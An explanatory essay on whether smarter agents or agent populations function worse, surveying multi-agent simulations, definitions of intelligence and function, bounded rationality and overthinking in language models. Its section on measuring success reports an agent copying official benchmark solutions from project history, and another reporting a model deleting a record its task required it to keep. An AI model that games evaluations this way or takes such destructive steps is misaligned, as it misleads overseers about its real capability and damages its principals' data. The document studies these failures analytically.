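# Do more capable agents become less functional?

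## The claim and the people who have made versions of it

Several writers on artificial intelligence have claimed that making agents smarter can make them, or the systems they form, work worse. The idea has appeared in software engineering, in computer simulations of crowds and in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, and it has no single author or agreed wording. It also runs against ordinary experience. When a program plans badly, its developers look for a better planner.

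A supermarket example shows how the claim could be true. Twenty shoppers finish at the same moment and find two open tills. If each of them tosses a coin to choose a till, they will split into queues of roughly ten. If each instead has a phone app that shows which queue was shorter a minute ago, and walks to that till, all twenty stand in one line while the second cashier has nothing to do. Each shopper knows more than before, but the shop serves them at half the speed. One more step of reasoning doesn't help, because if all twenty foresee the rush and head for the other till, the crowd forms there instead. The app would help a single shopper who had it while the other nineteen tossed coins. *Collective Action Problems*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, makes the general point that intelligent agents can each act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none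 of them wants.

### The basic terms

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A person is an agent, and so is a robot vacuum cleaner, which senses the furniture and decides where to go next to clean the floor. Agents whose results depend on one another's actions make up a multi-agent system, such as drivers looking for parking spaces on the same street.

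Utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome. A commuter who would rather sit on the slow train than stand on the fast one gives the slow train the higher utility. The rule that assigns these numbers to every possible outcome is the commuter's utility function. Engineers can write a utility function for each agent and another for the whole system, and an outcome that rates higher on an agent's function may rate lower on the system's. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) deals with a case in which the agents are the routers that direct traffic through a computer network. Each router can do well on its own function while its choices make routing worse elsewhere in the network.

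A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, when the whole audience at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone sees only backs, so nobody sits, even though everyone would see just as well, and more comfortably, if they all sat. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for the agents in it.

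A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, an agent asked to arrange a dinner might read the user's calendar, look up restaurants and book a table.

### Four versions

The oldest of the four versions is advice to programmers. In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* (1998), the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings listed mistakes that developers make when they build software out of agents, by which they meant self-contained problem-solving programs that act on their own and interact with one another. One of the mistakes is "Your agents use too much AI". A developer reads about agents that can learn, plan or converse, and assumes that any respectable agent needs these abilities, which Wooldridge and Jennings call "feature envy". The developer then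 adds planners, theorem provers (which derive conclusions by formal logic) and reason maintenance systems (which keep track of what each belief rests on) until the agent is too overburdened to use. In this version of the claim, the software becomes less usable as the number of AI techniques inside the agent rises. Wooldridge and Jennings recommend starting with a minimum of AI and adding more as the system succeeds, a strategy they take from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who called it "useful first".

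They say that this works better "in general", so they are claiming that it usually does. They acknowledge that the paper contains no theorems or easily falsifiable experiments, and that their advice rests on a decade of building such systems, from industrial control to information retrieval on the internet. They object to depending on experimental research prototypes, which gives no reason to expect harm from a planner that works reliably.

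The next entry on their list is the opposite mistake, "Your agents have no intelligence". It covers ordinary distributed programs, and even web pages with a little processing behind them, that people had begun to market as agents. The two mistakes do different kinds of harm, so they aren't the ends of one scale with the right amount of intelligence somewhere in the middle. Too much AI leaves the developer with software that doesn't work. Wooldridge and Jennings never say that the simple programs run badly, only that the word "agent" loses its meaning, buyers are disappointed and developers become cynical.

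A year later, Wooldridge and Jennings (1999) softened the first warning in a revised article, *Software Engineering with Agents*. It describes the minimum-AI approach as "more successful, if short-term", which treats simple agents only as a starting point. The article also describes their own system, ADEPT, which managed British Telecom's process for preparing quotes to install networks. Each department and each member of staff had an agent, and the agents negotiated over who would do what for whom, and on what terms. The agents contained little AI by the standards of the time. They planned by looking up partial plans in a library, and the developers used AI techniques only for negotiating and reacting to unexpected events. ADEPT illustrates the advice more than it tests it, because the article doesn't compare the system with a version that had more AI, and Wooldridge and Jennings concede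 that the project needed stronger evaluation.

A milder form of the warning also passed into teaching. In a lecture slide, *Pitfalls of Agent Development*, Vidal tells students to use only the techniques that help solve the problem and not to believe that their agents have to be smart. He adds that people are already smart and that an agent can sometimes exploit that. On this reading, extra intelligence is often unnecessary, which is a much weaker claim than that it does damage.

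Rand and Stonedahl, in *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort* (2007), study a group of agents rather than a single program. They ask whether the amount of thinking each agent does about its own actions affects the whole system, using a puzzle that the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994. A hundred people in Santa Fe like to hear Irish music at the El Farol bar on Thursdays, but nobody enjoys the evening if more than sixty turn up, so each must guess how many others will go. In Rand and Stonedahl's version, as each agent uses more computation every week to improve its predictions, the town gets less use out of the bar, which is something the agents themselves don't care about.

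Rand and Stonedahl hypothesize that as agents gain computing power, they use the bar better at first and then worse. Agents with hardly any computing power behave more or less at random and leave the bar underused. Agents with a moderate amount find rules that predict attendance fairly well, and because each has found a different imperfect rule, some go and some stay home. Agents with a great deal all refine their rules against the same short record of past attendance until the rules resemble each other. They then make similar choices, and at the extreme the whole town goes or the whole town stays home. Rand and Stonedahl claim only that this *sometimes* happens. They call their simulation findings tentative and allow that the connection between computing power and the use of a resource "may be impossible to discover in general".

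The third version is about consistency. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, gave the name "hot mess theory" to the idea that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In his sense, an agent is coherent to the degree that it seems to pursue a single fixed utility function, and incoherent to the degree that it undermines itself. He was arguing against the well-known fear that a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it so single-mindedly that it would destroy everything in its way. That fear assumes that great intelligence brings great coherence. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this, partly because people are the most intelligent animals and have many contradictory aims, and partly because complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only to achieve one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, and he expected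 it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and so more complex.

The claim is that coherence usually falls as intelligence rises. He supported it with an informal survey of fellow scientists, which he called a pilot. He also saw that the trend might break down, since a sufficiently intelligent agent could examine its own behaviour and make itself more consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) later took up the question with measurements on AI models.

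Sohl-Dickstein could be right that smarter agents are less coherent even if the broader claim, that they work worse, is wrong. He treats an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent with 10 units of capability and a coherent fraction of 0.8 applies 8 units to its objective, while an agent with 30 units and a fraction of 0.5 applies 15, nearly twice as much despite being less coherent. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub finds Sohl-Dickstein's arguments too weak for his conclusions about risk, and thinks it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is.

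The most recent version revisits the bar problem with language models as the agents. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) imagine agents that each run a device, a factory or a data centre and decide each round whether to request one unit of a limited supply, such as electricity or bandwidth. If the requests exceed the supply, the system overloads. Mori and Johnson claim that the supply becomes less safe as the language models behind the agents get larger. They treat model size as a sign of capability and judge safety by how often and how badly the system overloads. Their explanation, which is close to Rand and Stonedahl's, is that agents that reason in similar ways from the same recent history make the same decision at the same time, so a little unpredictability protects the system.

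They write in summary that "smarter AI-agents can behave dumber", which means only that this sometimes happens. Elsewhere in the same abstract they say without qualification that the more capable agents increased the rate of failure, but there they are describing their own runs, and they acknowledge that model size was not the only thing that varied. Writing alone in March 2026, Johnson again said only that increasing intelligence "can worsen" collective outcomes, depending on how much of the resource there is for each agent.

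### How strong the claims are

None of these authors claims that greater capability must make an agent or a system work worse. Wooldridge and Jennings describe what usually happens to development projects, Sohl-Dickstein describes a tendency, and the two papers on shared resources describe something that can happen under certain conditions. These claims require different evidence. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, but showing a tendency takes many cases and some account of how they were chosen. A single counterexample would disprove a claim that greater capability must make things worse.

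The claim tends to become stronger as later papers repeat it. Mori and Johnson write that the earlier "computational effort" literature established an inverse relationship between agents' computing ability and their use of a resource. Rand and Stonedahl, whose title contains that phrase, claimed much less. They hypothesized that use would rise with computation before it fell.

The four versions don't form a single thesis. They describe different kinds of failure: a program too cluttered to run, a half-empty bar, a person with contradictory aims and an overloaded power supply. Evidence for one does little to support the others. The two resource papers are the closest pair, because in both the failure comes from the agents' decisions becoming more alike. Wooldridge and Jennings's argument and Sohl-Dickstein's would apply even to a single agent on its own.

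Other researchers have made claims that are easier to defend. Han's *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) opens with the sentence "More capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable collective." That would be true even if extra capability never did harm and only sometimes failed to help. Han argues that a group may hold all the information it needs and still fail because the information never reaches the decision-maker or gets mixed with unreliable reports on the way. A stronger model makes better use of the information it receives, but it still depends on others to pass that information on.

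In an older version of the claim, the direction of the effect depends on circumstances. In *Be Patient and Tolerate Imprecision* (1999), Rustogi and Singh studied how agents coordinate without a central controller. They considered factors including how much the agents know, how many choices they have, how slow they are to change course (their inertia) and how precise the coordination has to be. They found that the relationship of knowledge or choice to coordination can change, or even reverse, depending on the levels of inertia and required precision.

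## What "smart" and "functional" must mean before the claim can be tested

Wooldridge and Jennings judged how smart an agent was by the AI techniques inside it, Rand and Stonedahl by how much it computed each week, and Mori and Johnson by the size of its language model. An agent could become smarter by one of these measures and less smart by another. Their measures of failure differed just as much. Anyone testing the claim has to choose one measure of capability and one of function, and for some pairs that choice alone determines the result.

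### Ways of being smarter

A taxi driver can be smarter than her colleagues in several ways. She may have more information, such as a map of tonight's roadworks, or a better memory for which streets flood. She may do more computation per decision, comparing twenty routes where the others compare two. She may model other people more deeply, avoiding the ring road because she expects every driver who heard the traffic report to take it. She may learn faster, getting to know a new city in a month instead of a year. Or she may do well across many tasks, and also make a good cook or accountant.

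An agent can have one of these abilities without another. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes two toy environments that separate memory from planning. The first rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its last one, so the agent has to remember what it just did. The second is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, and climbing gives none until the agent slides down and gets a much larger one. An agent that remembers its past actions but doesn't plan ahead does well in the first environment but stays at the bottom of the slide in the second.

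For the broadest sense, doing well over many tasks, Legg and Hutter offer a definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn this sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled so the total never exceeds 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so a complicated environment has a high K. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over every environment that a program can describe. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight.

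In an invented example with two environments, a coin-guessing game needs a program of 3 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/8, and chess needs 10 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/1,024. (Real programs would be far longer.) A chess computer with an expected reward of 0.99 at chess and 0 at coin-guessing scores about 0.001. A simple learning program with an expected reward of 0.6 at coin-guessing and 0 at chess scores 0.075, more than seventy times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, below a basic program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. The basic program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

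The ranking depends on the weights. If coins and chess counted equally, the chess computer would rank higher, by 0.99 to 0.6. Legg and Hutter justify the extra weight on simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute K exactly for every environment, so building a usable test from the formula isn't straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Experimenters usually use a cruder measure instead, such as a model's size, its score on a fixed set of tasks or the amount of reasoning it may do before it answers.

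Because Υ adds up results from many environments, an agent with a higher score can still do worse in a particular one. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note only by answering yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player would keep saying yes, but the man intends to shoot the player for saying yes in round thirteen. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

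### Ways of working well

"Functional" also has several meanings. Suppose a company uses a software agent to book its employees' travel. The simplest measure is task success, the share of requests that end in a valid ticket. A stricter measure is success net of cost, which subtracts what the company pays for the agent's computing and for the time staff spend waiting. A third is consistency, whether the same request gets the same result on two days.

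Another measure is how well the agent serves its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, which here is the company. A flight at four in the morning with three changes is a valid ticket, even if nobody at the company wanted it. An agent can become very good at hitting a target that only approximates what its principal wants. The last measure is the effect on the whole system. If every company's agent holds five seats while it compares prices, the planes look full and everybody finds it harder to book.

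These measures can move in opposite directions in a single experiment. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running every task five times. Larger models generally did better on robustness, safety and calibration (how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right), but smaller models often did as well or better on consistency. People could therefore cite this experiment for or against the claim that larger models work worse, depending on which measure they use.

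Their consistency score can't measure function on its own. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. Hägele and colleagues use another measure, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts.

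Even plain task success can mislead. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. For some problems, the files given to the agent included the project's history, where it could find the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the solution on 15.9 per cent of the problems at low reasoning effort and on 75 per cent at its "extra high" setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the higher setting dropped from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. A copied fix may satisfy a programmer who only wants a bug gone, but the original score would mislead somebody who needs an agent for problems that nobody has solved yet.

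Engineers sometimes use "functional" to mean that a design can scale up. Moss, in *The Cost of Rational Agency*, criticises an IBM model of a market in which software brokers buy articles from a source and sell them to software consumers, with each agent maximising its expected utility. To keep the mathematics manageable, the IBM team assumed that every article belonged to a single category and ignored differences between consumers. Moss argues that the calculations become intractable without such restrictions, so a system of utility-maximising agents can't reach a useful size. His objection is that designers can't build a realistic market from these agents, not that the agents choose badly.

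### When the definitions decide the answer

If being smart means choosing whatever gives the best expected result on the same measure we use to judge function, then the smarter agent can't have the worse expected result, and the claim contradicts itself. The smarter agent can still be unlucky, as in the game with the ten-dollar notes. Including the resources used for thinking in the measure doesn't remove the contradiction, because the smartest agent is then the one that stops thinking at the right moment, an idea theorists develop as bounded optimality.

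Other definitions almost guarantee that the claim is true. If "functional" means simple or predictable, then almost any added ability makes an agent less functional. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees is easier to predict than one that learns when the family comes home, but we can't infer from this which one keeps the house warmer or uses less gas.

The claim can be tested only if researchers measure capability and function separately, so that either could rise without the other. If an experimenter ranks agents by their scores on programming problems and then measures function by their success on similar problems, the higher-ranked agents will almost certainly do better. That result would reflect the similarity of the tests more than the relationship between capability and function.

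No single set of measures will suit every case. Boschetti's *Rationality, complexity and self-organisation* examines games used to study competition and cooperation, and suggests that a useful definition of rationality depends on the structure of the problem. For a driver alone on the road, a good decision is one that gets her home quickly. In traffic, she also has to predict what other drivers will do, and we will misjudge her decisions if our definition leaves this out.

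### Capable agents and selfish agents

A definition can also include an assumption about what agents want. Economists often describe a rational agent as one that maximises its utility, and readers can easily take this to mean an agent that cares only about its own profit. If a group of such selfish agents does badly, people may blame intelligence for a failure that selfishness caused.

In *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), a panel discussion, Castelfranchi objects to equating rationality with self-interest. He calls rationality an "empty shell" because it concerns how an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it has. An agent that cares about its group, art or its reputation can be as rational as one that cares about money. Altruism may make an agent less competitive, but it doesn't make its reasoning any worse, and selfish agents can also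 plan badly. Castelfranchi adds that this point is separate from bounded rationality, the fact that real agents have limited time, information and computing power.

An experiment on capability should hold the agents' goals fixed. If selfish agents get better at planning and the system performs worse, the experimenter can then test equally good planners that care about the group's total payoff. If the loss disappears, selfishness and capability caused it together, and the designers have a choice of remedies. Castelfranchi says agents can be made to respect a collective interest either through outside incentives, such as a tax on pollution, or through a built-in concern for the group.

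His fellow panellist Binmore, an economist, doubted the second remedy for human societies, because a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints". Software designers have more freedom because they can write the goals of the agents they build, though not those of other people's agents. Another panellist, Doran, pointed out that how much an agent should know about its society depends on which property of the system one wants to maximise, which is different for robots collecting pucks together than for people trying to live happily.

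### Always, on average or sometimes

Once we measure capability and function separately and fix the goals, we can write function as F(capability, environment, other agents), where the environment includes the task. The claim is that F falls as capability rises. We include the environment and other agents because the same agent can function well in one environment but badly in another, or well alone but badly around other agents.

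Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, showed that a program's score can depend heavily on whether other programs are present. They placed simple programs in a world of nine cells, where one moving character left rewards behind it and another left penalties. Alone in this world, a program that followed the rewarding character averaged slightly more than 0.5 per step on a scale from −1 to 1. Three programs that learned by trial and error were approaching that score after 10,000 steps, and a program that moved at random averaged 0. When the researchers put all of these into the world together, along with an "oracle" that could foresee the rewarding character's next move, the learners did no better than the random mover.

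Nobody had made the learners less capable. Some loss was unavoidable, because the agents were competing for limited reward and six equal agents would have got at most about 0.17 each, but the learners fell far below an equal share. They kept a table with an entry for each situation they might see, and every additional agent multiplied the number of situations, which slowed their learning so much that they were worse off. When the researchers removed the oracle and the follower, the learners still scored below 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Two of the three got close to 0.2 only when the random mover was also gone and they had 100,000 steps to learn.

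With F written this way, the claim has three versions. The strongest is that the more capable agent has a lower F in every environment and with any other agents. One counterexample refutes this version. It also refutes the claim that greater capability necessarily makes agents less functional, because if capability alone were enough to cause the loss, no choice of task or other agents could prevent it.

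A weaker claim is that F falls on average. Testing it requires a rule for how much each environment counts, and the choice of rule matters here just as it mattered whether chess counted as much as guessing coins. The claim is false if the weighted average of F stays level or rises.

The weakest claim is that F falls in some environments. One case is enough to prove it, but refuting it would require showing that greater capability does no harm in any environment, which no finite set of experiments can do. The claim is also close to trivial if we may invent the environment. Whenever two agents would act differently in some situation, a designer can build a game that rewards the less capable agent's action, as the man with the gun does. The claim becomes interesting only when it concerns specific environments that people actually build or live in.

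Experiments on reasoning effort illustrate these differences. Many language models have a setting that controls how much they reason before they act, so a researcher can increase the computation without changing the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that higher effort improved accuracy in 15 of 36 runs and did not improve it in the other 21. Those 21 runs may include some in which accuracy stayed the same, so they don't show that higher effort hurts on average. Sun and colleagues describe the result more strongly, writing that higher effort "reduced accuracy in the majority of its runs".

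On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five new ones. Each task ran only once at each setting, and an agent's result on the same task can vary between runs, so the drop may not mean that more computation did harm.

Even the weakest claim needs repeated trials, because luck alone can make an agent seem to get worse at some tasks. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of the 89 tasks at either setting, the chance that it solves a given task at the lower setting and fails it at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. About 14 tasks will seem to have got worse and another 14 to have got better, though the agent's chance of solving them is the same. Sun and colleagues ran a different set of programming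 tasks four times each and found reversals at about the rate that chance would produce, so they don't claim that extra effort lowered the model's chance of solving those tasks.

Comparing two levels of capability may not be enough either. Rand and Stonedahl expected function to rise with computation and then fall, and two points on such a curve could show a gain, a loss or no change. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed more tasks at higher effort. But in one set of conditions, it used 13,274 tokens (small pieces of text that users pay for) per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Someone who compared only low with high would conclude that more reasoning reduces the tokens used per solved task, and someone who compared only medium with high would conclude the opposite.

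### One agent or all of them

A study also has to specify whether one agent became more capable while the others stayed the same (a one-agent upgrade) or all of them became more capable together (a population upgrade).

Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for two jobs, so each has a 20 per cent chance. One pays £200 for interview coaching, which raises her chance to 50 per cent and lowers everyone else's to about 17 per cent. Her friends see the result, and by the next round all ten applicants have had coaching. Each has a 20 per cent chance again and is £200 poorer. The company still fills two jobs, but if coaching makes weak candidates sound like strong ones, it may hire worse people.

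A study would find that the added capability from coaching helps when only one applicant gets it, but that coaching costs £2,000 and achieves nothing when all ten do. Both findings would be correct, and neither predicts the other. Warnings that smarter agents will harm a system usually concern upgrades to the whole population, so evidence from improving one agent alone can't settle them. Conversely, even if coaching is useless when everyone gets it, an individual applicant may still be worse off without it.

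### Worse than what?

Any finding that agents did worse depends on the baseline they are compared with. In the nine-cell world, an agent that moves at random averages 0 when it is alone. With five others present, it averaged slightly less than 0, because the others had taken most of the rewards and left the penalties. So a score of 0, which is chance level for a lone agent, is slightly better than chance in that group.

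Groups raise the same difficulty. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, asks whether collaboration can make a group of programs more intelligent than its most intelligent member, or whether the members can disturb one another and make the group less intelligent. Majority voting shows that both can happen. Three agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, are right about 65 per cent of the time when they vote. If an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two partners who guess yes or no at random, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time. That is better than the average member, at 63 per cent, but much worse than the best one, so whether the group helped depends on whether it is compared with its average member or its best.

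Research on people gives another reason to measure a group directly. According to *Superminds Test* (2026), Woolley and colleagues found that a single factor predicted how well a human group performed across many different tasks. This factor depended more on the members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on individual ability. *Superminds Test* applies the same approach to societies of AI agents, using structured tasks that test different levels of group ability. The human result may not hold for AI agents, but researchers can't find out just by adding up the agents' individual scores.

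### One pair of agents, two verdicts

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose an online shop tests two agents on the same 100 refund requests. The first, Thorough, reads each customer's whole history and issues refunds itself. The second, Quick, reads only the latest message and passes anything unusual to the staff. Thorough uses more information and computation, so it is more capable in both senses.

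| Measure (invented numbers) | Thorough | Quick | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests settled correctly, out of 100 | 90 | 75 | Thorough |
| Total cost of running the agent | $200 | $50 | Quick |
| Correct settlements per $100 spent | 45 | 150 | Quick |
| Worst single mistake | $1,000 paid to the wrong customer | A day's delay | Quick |

The more capable agent is more functional by success rate, but less functional by success per dollar or by worst result. If we subtract the cost instead of dividing by it, the result depends on how much a correct settlement is worth to the shop. At $20 each, Thorough leads by $1,600 to $1,450. At $10 they tie, and at $5 Quick leads by $325 to $250. These figures exclude Thorough's $1,000 mistake, which would put Quick ahead at all three values.

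Real agents differ in similar ways. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compares two programs, Codex and Claude Code, that build predictive models on their own. Their results were of comparable quality, but the median run cost $0.60 with Codex and $4.19 with Claude Code. Worst results can differ too, even for one model. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At its highest effort setting, the model did more checking but deleted a record that the task required it to keep. At a lower setting, it passed. One run at each setting proves little about GLM-5.2, but the deletion is the kind of error that a success rate would count as just another failure. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a catastrophe that happens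 once in 100 runs.

### A checklist for reading a study

- Which measure of capability went up, and did anything else change with it, such as the maker of the model or the agents' goals?
- Could function have gone either way, or do the two measures overlap?
- Is the loss to the agent, to its principal or to the whole system, and does the measure include costs and rare disasters?
- Did one agent improve or all of them, and could the others respond?
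- What is the baseline: the same agents before the upgrade, agents that choose at random, or the best member of the group?
- How many levels of capability did the researchers compare, and how often did they repeat each trial?
- Who chose the environments, and do the results support "always", "on average" or only "sometimes"?

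## When further thinking costs more than it gains

Extra ability can do harm even when there is only one agent. Thinking takes time, and the world may change before the agent has finished. A goalkeeper who calculates exactly where a penalty will cross the line, but finishes a second after the kick, would have done better to guess.

### How much thinking is enough

Suppose an agent's plan is worth U(t) = 1 − e^(−t) after t units of thinking, where 1 is the value of a perfect plan. Each unit of thinking improves the plan, but by less than the one before. The first adds 0.63 and the second adds 0.23. Suppose also that each unit of delay subtracts 0.1 from this value, because the opportunity shrinks while the agent thinks. The net value is then 1 − e^(−t) − 0.1t.

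| Time spent thinking | Quality of the plan | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The agent should stop thinking when the gain from a little more thought equals the loss from delay, which is 0.1 per unit of time. The plan improves at the rate e^(−t), which falls to 0.1 when t is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. An agent that thinks for 6 units gets a worse result than one that stops at 2.3, because the delay outweighs the improvement in its plan. If the world changes twice as fast, so that the loss is 0.2 per unit, the best time to stop is about 1.6.

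The loss comes from thinking too long, not from being good at it. An agent that thinks twice as fast should stop after 1.5 units, which gives it 0.80. If it thinks for 2.3 units out of habit, it still gets 0.76, more than the slower agent's best. So in this example, greater capability helps if it means speed, but only up to a point if it means computation per decision, which is how Rand and Stonedahl measured it.

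Real agents rarely know a curve like this in advance. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, pointed out in 1955 that people take the first option that meets some standard instead of searching every option for the best one. This is called satisficing. A flat-hunter who wants two bedrooms for under £1,000 takes the first flat that qualifies, without checking whether the next one is better.

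A simple satisficing rule can match or beat more elaborate statistical procedures. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein found this in a simulated contest, which Das (2006) describes in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*. Das thinks a simple rule can win only if it is the better method of inference or has useful knowledge of its environment built in. He also complains that satisficing gives the designer no way to decide how high to set the standard or which of two rules is better.

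The statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which means maximising expected utility, from type II rationality, which means maximising it after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. In the table, a type I agent would never stop thinking, because more thought always improves the plan a little, while a type II agent would stop at 2.3.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to each step of thinking. They defined the value of a computation as the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after it, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. Suppose a driver knows that the main road takes 30 minutes, and that the back road takes 20 minutes one day in five and 35 on the other days, an average of 32. Without checking the traffic, she would take the main road.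 Checking lets her take the back road on its fast days, which lowers her average drive to 28 minutes. That saves two minutes of driving, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes. If the back road never took less than 31 minutes, checking would be useless however quick it was, because no result could change her choice.

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so it takes time too. Das uses an argument from the economist John Conlisk to explain the difficulty. If an agent includes the time and effort of thinking in its problem, the problem gets larger, and thinking about the larger problem also takes time and effort, and so on without end. Researchers usually ignore this regress after the first level.

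Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided it by judging the program instead of each decision. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program for the same machine does better on average in the same environment. *Bounded Rationality* (Smith, 2004), a student paper that summarises their work, contrasts this with calculative rationality, in which an agent, like the late goalkeeper, eventually finds the answer that would have been best when it began to deliberate.

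Under bounded optimality, the designer does the hard thinking once, in advance. Das considers this the right goal, but he warns that for most realistic problems nobody can find the best program or prove that they have found it. Which program is best also depends on the problems the designer expects the agent to meet. An agent that has to hold conversations, order food and book flights may not be the best agent for any of these jobs, because computing power it spends on one is not available for the others. By this standard, adding a slow planner to a robot in a fast-changing world may make its program worse, even though the robot can now solve harder problems.

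### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulation for studying this trade-off. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and its world. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way to decide when to think would depend on the environment. They first tested a strategy that Pollack had helped propose two years earlier, in which an agent uses its existing plans to screen out most new options before spending time on them.

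In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how firmly they kept to a plan. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders constantly. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent needed to make a plan.

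Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better. They stopped pursuing holes that had disappeared and took advantage of new ones.

Whether replanning is worthwhile depends on how long planning takes as well as how fast the world changes. In an invented example, a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one tick of the clock, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 ticks. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 30, which is 18 ticks later. If the hole closes at tick 3, however, the bold agent walks on until tick 12, while the cautious agent finds out at tick 5 and saves 7 ticks. Caution therefore saves time on average only if more than about 72 per cent of holes close this way. If planning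 takes half a tick, caution adds only 4.5 ticks when the hole stays open and still saves 7 when it closes, so the threshold falls to about 39 per cent.

An ideal agent would reconsider its plan only when doing so would change the plan. In 2001, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge tried to approximate this by building Russell and Wefald's calculation into an agent. As it ran, the agent estimated whether reconsidering was worth more than acting on its current plan. In their tests, it outperformed agents whose designers had decided in advance when they would reconsider. Tileworld is a toy environment, but these experiments isolate the effect of thinking more often unusually well, because researchers can change how often an agent thinks without changing how well it plans.

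### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning "overthinking" when it is wasteful or harmful. Some overthinking delays the answer without improving it, as with the cautious agents. But longer reasoning can also make the answer worse, whereas in the formula above quality only rises.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which further thinking makes models do worse. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In one family of tasks, a question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are; the answer is always two.

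Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of these questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. When the distracting material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and when the researchers controlled how much it reasoned, more reasoning improved its accuracy on the questions with code. In the transcripts, models focus on the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer and then return to the details.

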